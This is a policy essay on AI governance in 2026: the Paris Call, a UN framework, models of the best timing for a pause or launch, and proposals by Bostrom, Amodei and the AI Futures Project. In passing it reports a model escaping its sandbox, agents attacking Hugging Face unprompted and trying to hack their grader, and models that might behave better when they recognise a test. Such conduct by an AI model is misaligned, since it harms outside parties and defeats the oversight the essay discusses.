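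Hartzog and Silbey give three reasons. First, people who hand their work to AI don't develop the expertise that older colleagues used to pass on. Second, AI skips the stages of a decision at which someone might object or change course. In court, for example, a judge has to give reasons and answer for them, and Hartzog and Silbey fear this accountability will disappear if AI makes legal decisions. Third, people who spend their time with personalised machines get less practice dealing with one another, so they become less willing to accept common rules.

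A regulator of AI could have the same problems. If AI writes every technical analysis at a safety agency, new officials may never learn to do one themselves. Within a decade, the agency might have nobody who can tell when an analysis is wrong, and it might depend on the companies it is supposed to supervise.

Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied that Hartzog and Silbey compare AI with idealised institutions and should compare it with real ones. Many people can't afford a lawyer, so their choice is between imperfect help from AI and no help. Perlman recommends judging each use of AI by its costs and benefits. He disclosed that Claude had helped draft the reply.

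Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, published a review of this exchange. The reviewer finds Perlman's question fair but partly beside the point, because an institution could produce more and still lose the norms that make people trust it. The reviewer reads Hartzog and Silbey as making a precautionary argument that a catastrophic and irreversible loss justifies more caution than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would. But the reviewer also compares AI to fuel on a house already on fire, noting that institutions were declining long before AI.

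Polling supports the last point. Gallup found that Americans' average confidence in major institutions fell from 48% in 1979 to 27% in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT. It is therefore hard to blame AI for most of the loss, although the polling is little guide to AI's future effects. The evidence so far doesn't justify calling AI a "death sentence" for institutions. But if AI speeds up their decline even modestly, they will be weaker by the time anyone who plans to wait needs them to act. Agencies can limit the damage by having junior staff do some analyses without AI and by requiring a named official to explain each important decision.

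### What the declarations of November 2026 require

On 9 November 2026, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, together with ten companies and four civil society groups. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but not Google or Meta, according to Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026). The United States and China were not among the first signers, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the meeting.

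ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the promises. Developers promise to tell the public about their models' abilities and known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate the models, and set up ways to shut them down. Governments promise to give whistleblowers confidential channels and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including across borders. All participants promise to work toward a common way to evaluate models for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and to publish the results that are not sensitive.

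The Paris Call creates no legal duties. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports a complaint by the French group CeSIA that the text has no means of enforcement. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, the Canadian law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau agrees with everything in the declaration but expects it to fail unless regulators follow up.

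Two weeks later, the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that the framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency rules, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that can't do this alone.

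This is not binding either, and the framework itself would have limited force. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports that Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said the framework was neither a treaty nor a regulation. It would give countries a structure for building their own safety systems. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing, and no named donors for a proposed fund of about $3 billion to help poorer countries.

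Many of those countries have little capacity to build on. Gill cited figures that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. A framework could help there even without the great powers, because a hospital in a poor country can suffer an AI-assisted attack wherever the model was developed.

A year is a short time for the UN. Its members agreed in September 2024 to create a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue between governments. They formally established both in August 2025, and the panel published its first preliminary report in July 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026). Those steps took 21 months and imposed no restrictions. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to finish the framework.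 But governments' interest is growing quickly. Gill told Goldberg, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, that 135 countries mentioned AI in their speeches to the General Assembly in 2026, up from about 50 a year earlier.

Canadian Lawyer's *Canada signs Council of Europe AI convention to address global risks* describes a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy that the Council of Europe adopted in May 2024. Countries that ratify it take on legal obligations, but they can exempt national security and have a lot of freedom in how they deal with private companies. The treaty would do little to control the training of dangerous models.

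Governments could make the newer promises enforceable without waiting for a treaty. Macron told the Bridgetown summit that 18 heads of state and government had signed the Paris Call, and argued that companies should have to accept its principles before they can sell in the signatories' markets. This resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, and would work best if large economies took part. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants buyers to insist on being able to cut off a model in an emergency. A small country could demand that in its own contracts, but a large company would have little reason to agree unless other buyers demanded it too.

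Voluntary promises have sometimes become law. In May 2024, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, with no penalty for failing to do so. Sixteen months later, California passed a law requiring large developers to publish them. The companies had already shown that they could publish frameworks, which made it harder for them to argue that the law was unworkable. The Paris Call's promise of outside evaluation could also become law, and Illinois has already gone further by requiring annual audits.

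## Whether to slow AI down now or near the end

Laws and treaties take years to negotiate, so some people want to slow AI development to give governments more time, but they disagree about when. Slowing down now would give regulators and safety researchers time while AI is still fairly weak. Slowing down later, when companies are close to building superintelligence, would let researchers study the most dangerous systems, but by then companies and governments may be unable or unwilling to stop.

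### How long to wait before a launch

Imagine that someone could launch superintelligence whenever they chose. Today the launch would cause a catastrophe with probability P, and safety research lowers this risk at a rate r each year. Waiting has its own hazard, m, which is the chance each year of losing the benefits of superintelligence for some other reason. After a wait of t years, the chance that things go well is:

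e^(−m × t) × (1 − P × e^(−r × t))

Let R be the launch risk that remains at a given moment. Waiting a little longer lowers it in proportion to r × R. The cost of waiting is m × (1 − R), because the hazard takes something away only if the launch would have succeeded. The best moment to launch is when r × R = m × (1 − R), which means:

launch when R has fallen to m ÷ (m + r)

The value of m depends on whose interests count. People alive today have about 40 years left on average, so for them it is the ordinary death rate of about 2.5% a year. For someone concerned with humanity's survival, it is the risk of extinction from other causes, which might be 0.1% a year. If P is 50% and r is 20%, the higher hazard means launching when the risk reaches 11%, after about 7.5 years. The lower hazard means waiting about 23 years, until the risk is 0.5%. Other rates of safety progress give these results:

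| Yearly fall in launch risk | Best wait if the hazard is 2.5% | Best wait if the hazard is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 118 years |
| 10% | 9.2 years | 39 years |
| 20% | 7.5 years | 23 years |
| 50% | 4.7 years | 11 years |

At the higher hazard, waiting is pointless if safety progress is very slow, and a long wait is unnecessary if progress is fast. At the lower hazard, slow progress is a reason to wait more than a century. Two people who agree on every fact about AI can therefore disagree by decades about when to launch it if they assume different hazards.

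The formula assumes that safety improves at a steady rate. If it improves in bursts, a delay helps most during a burst, so much of the argument about timing concerns when safety will improve fastest.

### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses a model of this kind and counts only the interests of people already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects superintelligence to find treatments for most diseases and for ageing. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

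If medicine kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, people could expect to live about 1,400 more years instead of 40. Launching immediately would then raise life expectancy if (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any risk below 97%. This threshold compares launching now with never launching, so it doesn't justify accepting a 97% risk if waiting would lower it.

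The 97% comes almost entirely from the assumption about life extension. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would give a threshold of 33%. Leaving out future generations matters even more, because extinction would prevent all of them from existing. Bostrom leaves that question for later work, and notes that a 2003 paper of his found that very long delays could be best for future generations if they made extinction less likely. His conclusion is useful to people who share his starting point, but gives little guidance to those mainly concerned with humanity's survival.

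Even people who care only about themselves would choose different launch dates. With the 50% starting risk and 20% rate of progress used above, a person with 12 years left to live should want to wait about 2.7 years, and a person with 60 years left should want to wait about 9.4 years. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to people who are badly off would favour an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose.

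He then drops the assumption of steady progress. Before AGI exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can test the actual system and use it to help with the research, so he expects safety to improve in stages:

- For weeks or months, progress is very rapid.
- For about another year, it is still fast.
- For several years after that, it is about as fast as before AGI.
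- Eventually it becomes very slow.

Bostrom finds that the best plan is often to reach AGI quickly, then pause for a few months to a few years before using it widely. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some versions of his model, even speeding up AGI development is worthwhile, because the period of rapid safety progress then starts sooner.

An invented example shows why the pause is short. Suppose AGI arrives with a 30% launch risk, and a year of work halves that to 15%, after which each further year cuts the remaining risk by 10%. At a hazard of 2.5%, waiting longer would be worthwhile only if each year cut the risk by more than about 14%, so it is better to launch. At a hazard of 0.1%, it would be better to wait another 27 years. The short pause therefore depends on whose interests Bostrom chooses to count, but the value of pausing after AGI arrives does not.

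Testing lets a developer follow a rule for responding to evidence instead of a fixed date. In Bostrom's version, the developer initially considers seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, equally likely, for an average of 50%. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk. One pass lowers the estimated risk to about 20%, and one failure raises it to about 80%, before counting any improvement to the system. But such tests don't distinguish well between a 10% risk and a 20% risk. They would also be much less informative if a model could recognise a test and behave better during it. The Claude models that voice suspicion of being evaluated might one day do this.

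Bostrom doesn't recommend a particular policy, because a badly run pause could do more harm than good. A pause that came too early could make people unwilling to pause again, and one that exempted the armed forces could move AI research into secret military projects. AI could also advance explosively after a pause if chips and algorithms had kept improving during it.

### Arguments for pausing as soon as possible

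Many people in AI safety want to pause AI development eventually, but not yet. They argue that the most capable AI would be the best to study and the most helpful with research. They also suspect that governments and companies will tolerate a pause of only a few months, so using it on today's weaker models would be a waste. If a pause came early and the danger never became visible, the public might turn against all AI safety measures.

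Katja Grace, a researcher known for her surveys of AI experts, argued in 2026 for pausing as soon as possible. Nobody can stop the industry the moment they decide it is necessary, she argued, so AI would keep getting more dangerous while governments organised a pause. She warned that by the time everyone is confident a model is dangerous, it will be very late to start on one. Pausing once would also create the means to pause again and show that it could be done. She thinks many people dislike AI but feel powerless to affect it.

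Another writer added that stopping at human-level AI would be harder than stopping now. AI that can replace workers will be extremely valuable, so its owners will fight any pause. Such AI will probably also be better at making AI more capable than at making it safe, because capability is easier to measure. Once a few people with a good model can do the work of a large research team, secret projects will be harder to find. The writer conceded that mass unemployment could turn the public against AI and make a later pause easier.

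One reader of these arguments doubted that doing something once always makes it easier to do again, since COVID-19 restrictions left many people more hostile to such measures. Another replied that pausing AI research, unlike a lockdown, would barely affect most people's daily lives. Others asked exactly what a pause would stop. A ban on training runs above a certain size is different from a ban on new data centres, and either would need a condition for ending it.

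An early pause may matter more for its effect on later pauses than for its direct benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause now would cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point and a pause near the end would cut it by 15 points, but the later pause has only a 30% chance of happening. Waiting for the later pause would then cut the expected risk by 4.5 points. If pausing now raised the chance of a later pause to 50%, the total cut would be 8.5 points. If it caused a backlash that lowered the chance to 10%, the total cut would be 2.5 points. In this example, pausing now is better unless it lowers the chance of a later pause below about 23%. Nobody has good evidence about whether an early pause would make a later one more or less likely, and one commenter considered the two equally likely.

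The danger of a backlash depends partly on whether AI is as risky as supporters of a pause believe. In their Knight Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures meant to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thinks many disagreements about slowing AI down come from different expectations about how fast it will otherwise advance. That seems right, since someone who expects decades of gradual progress has little reason to use up political support on a pause this year.

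Time will still matter if AI eventually does most of the safety research. Carlsmith expects this to help a lot, partly because human researchers are scarce and slow. But he points out that the AI needs enough time to finish each stage before developers build the next system.

### Slowing down alone or by agreement

A country or company that slows down alone can do so only until its rivals catch up, so it should use that limited time when safety research is most productive. This is the strongest reason to pause late, but it mostly disappears if every serious competitor agrees to stop, because an agreed pause can start early and continue as long as the agreement holds.

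AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts America's direct lead over China at about 4–8 months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because Chinese companies would slow down too. They train their models partly on the outputs of American ones and use algorithms that Americans discovered. An international agreement could last for years or even decades.

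If the United States slowed down alone, its lead over China might not be any smaller when it matters. If American companies rush to build superhuman AI before they can protect it from theft, China could steal it almost immediately. Companies that slowed down might end up further ahead if they used the time to improve their security.

Bostrom also finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to pause alone. Such a pause needs no new enforcement agency and ends when a rival catches up, so it is unlikely to become permanent. But the leading companies are only months apart, so the pause could last only months.

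In August 2026, OpenAI paused work on training its most advanced models and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed testing environment, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* says the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it intended to release and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, while Meta, as the headline suggests, was speeding up.

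In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to do safety and security work. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI said the pause really hurt it competitively and that it often doesn't know whether other companies follow similar standards. The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the company might slow down alongside others but that some might refuse.

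These pauses are evidence that a leading company will sometimes slow down without a law requiring it. But they were short and partial, and OpenAI chose when to end them. A company about to lose its lead would have much more reason to keep going.

Agreements, by contrast, can last but are hard to reach. *AI pause will likely backfire* predicted that supporters of a pause would fail to get enough international backing and would have to choose between a pause with too few countries and no pause. The AI Futures Project warns that if an agreement collapsed, countries would have accumulated large amounts of unused computing power, which they could suddenly turn to AI research.

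### A letter asking for the means to slow down

In July 2026, staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta called for preparation rather than an immediate pause. Their open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). More than 1,300 employees eventually signed, according to the Institute for Progress.

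The request appeals to people on both sides of the timing dispute, because those who want to stop now need those tools immediately and those who want to stop near the end need them by then. But the letter leaves open when governments should use them, so signing it is weak evidence that an employee would support a particular pause.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues examined the letter's claims and found empirical support for rapid progress toward fully automated AI research. The Institute for Progress, where Fist and Khan work, wants the United States to use its existing talks with China to write joint guidelines for managing rapid gains in AI capability, and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. This would keep cooperation possible without committing either country to slow down.

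### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei opposed earlier calls for a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers had no good use for the extra time. The models of that year couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any great extent. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

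Two developments changed Amodei's mind about slowing down. AI was speeding up the development of its successors, and in the summer a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. The agents also tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6–12 months a more capable group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks one or two extra years of alignment research could now greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn so much from studying current models.

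This is close to the argument for pausing late, except that Amodei believes the late period has already begun. A reader who accepts his view of 2023 could therefore agree with Grace about what to do in 2026. But by then the companies had built no means of slowing down together, which supports her warning that a pause takes time to organise.

He proposed three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-like access, democratic governments and companies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and the United States would seek an agreement with China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he also wanted tighter restrictions on China's access to chips, so that China would not take the lead if others slowed down. Anthropic immediately committed to letting in the evaluators.

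On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law for the companies with the most advanced models in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law's main speed limit would make a company wait 60–90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. The law would also let regulators stop companies from training or using models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match, but Amodei gives no values for the thresholds.

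The waiting period would have its greatest effect near the end. Suppose, with invented numbers, that building the next model takes 180 days of research with the old model, and that the company keeps using the old model while it waits. Ignoring the time the final training run takes, the total is:

| Speed-up from the new model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
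| 2 times | 90 days | 97 days | 120 days | 135 days |
| 10 times | 18 days | 31 days | 72 days | 99 days |

A 90-day wait makes development take 50% longer if the new model doubles the speed of research, and more than five times as long if it makes research ten times faster. The rule therefore slows companies down fairly little today, but could prevent a sudden acceleration later. It would not affect gains that companies could make with older models.

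Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, it also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and used the time to find and fix over 18,000 internal security problems. The number alone gives little indication of how serious the problems were, but it suggests even a short delay can be useful.

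Amodei still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, AI's benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the first reason doesn't apply to a pause that includes every relevant country, and wants Amodei to say whether he would support one. He also sees little explanation for Amodei's confidence on safety. These criticisms are fair because the case for 60–90 days instead of several years depends on how quickly safety research can reduce the risk.

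Some politicians want to go much further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar dismissed Amodei's proposal as insufficient and promoted a bill, written with Senator Bernie Sanders, to ban AI that humans can't control. With a permanent ban, no one would have to choose the right moment to slow down, but society would give up the benefits that Bostrom thinks justify a launch.

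### The AI Futures Project's plan

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which proposes an international effort to delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group thinks people can slow its arrival but not prevent it. A few weeks later, the group set out four ways in which the United States could begin alone:

- **A temporary pause.** Companies would use all their computing power to run existing models for customers, leaving none for building better ones.
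- **Fixed shares of computing power.** Companies would use at least 70% to serve customers and 25% for safety research, and would have to publish that research.
- **Older models for research.** Companies could use AI to help with AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier.
- **A limit on risk.** Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company, and the government would set a maximum.

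Under the publication rule, nobody has to decide which research counts as safety. A company that secretly used its safety allowance to make AI more capable would have to share the results with its competitors. The nine-month rule would slow progress most if AI could rapidly improve itself, so people who doubt that it can should expect little delay. One reader objected that AI could become much more capable before anyone saw how it behaved in use, and that it may be hard to say when training has finished.

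A more basic problem with fixed shares of computing power is that they provide most of the extra time while AI is still relatively weak. The AI Futures Project wants most of it later, when each step is more dangerous and the AI can do more to help. A limit on risk could target that period more precisely, and would reward a company for choosing a slower but safer method.

The group's example shows how hard such a limit would be to set. In it, a full-speed takeoff carries a 75% risk of an AI takeover, regulation could cut this to about 40%, and three companies each stay within a limit of roughly 1% a month. If the companies' risks are independent, the total risk reaches 40% after about 17 months and 66% after three years. A monthly limit would therefore have to fall as development slowed, or regulators would also need to limit the total.

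Everyone in the group is confident that the United States should slow AI sharply by the time it reaches "Automated Coder", the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI. Their median dates for reaching that point range from 2027 to 2030. Some think slowing sharply today would clearly help, while others expect little or no benefit. All of them support a moderate trial now, such as requiring companies to devote 5–20% of their computing power to safety, because officials would learn from it how to enforce stronger rules.

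This is a sensible compromise for anyone unsure how close the end is. It gives officials practice and creates a precedent without using up most of America's lead. It also reduces the danger that people will postpone a pause until everyone agrees AI has reached the right level, by which time AI may already be past that level.

### Whether the US government could act in time

The AI Futures Project says the government could require companies to slow down today with almost no preparation. A critic commenting on its plan replied that no existing law clearly allows this. The Supreme Court had recently refused to let the president use an emergency powers law to impose tariffs in peacetime, so that law is a doubtful basis for controlling AI. Another possible law, the Defense Production Act, exists mainly to make factories produce more, so using it to make data centres do less would be unusual.

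The critic estimated that a new law would take four to six years to become an enforceable rule, since Congress would have to pass it and an agency would then have to hire staff, consult the public and defend the rule in court. By the group's forecasts, that would probably be too late. Another reader pointed out that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. Both can be right, because Congress can quickly order companies to stop but can't immediately supply auditors who know how to check that they have stopped.

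Auditors' existing access is also fragile. METR's researchers work inside Anthropic because the company lets them, and it could withdraw permission if they found something that would stop a training run. Bank examiners, by contrast, have a legal right to enter. Mowshowitz adds that AI companies have not given evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

The US government may be able to delay a model's release without a new law. People debating a pause in mid-2026 mentioned a government request that OpenAI delay GPT-5.6 and government controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. One reader of the AI Futures plan described this as an unofficial policy of blocking models that the government considered a security risk. If so, officials can act quickly against a few American companies. But delaying a release doesn't stop a company from using the model internally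 to build a better one, and it prevents outside researchers from examining the model, so some supporters of a pause thought that delaying releases alone could make things worse.

The political response to Amodei's first essay was discouraging. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Trump called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", and that the Speaker of the House said Congress should not rush. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that China dismissed the essay as Cold War thinking. By late November, however, Amodei could cite a White House accord that supported outside evaluators at AI companies and a new hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Both would be useful if the two governments later decided to slow AI development, though neither limits its pace.

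Congress also had bills that would let officials act near the end. The Frontier Act, introduced in July by members of both parties, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep a way to shut their systems down. Such powers would be most useful if officials could recognise the danger before a company finished training the model. If officials had to prove that a catastrophe was imminent, they might not be able to act until after the safest time to stop.
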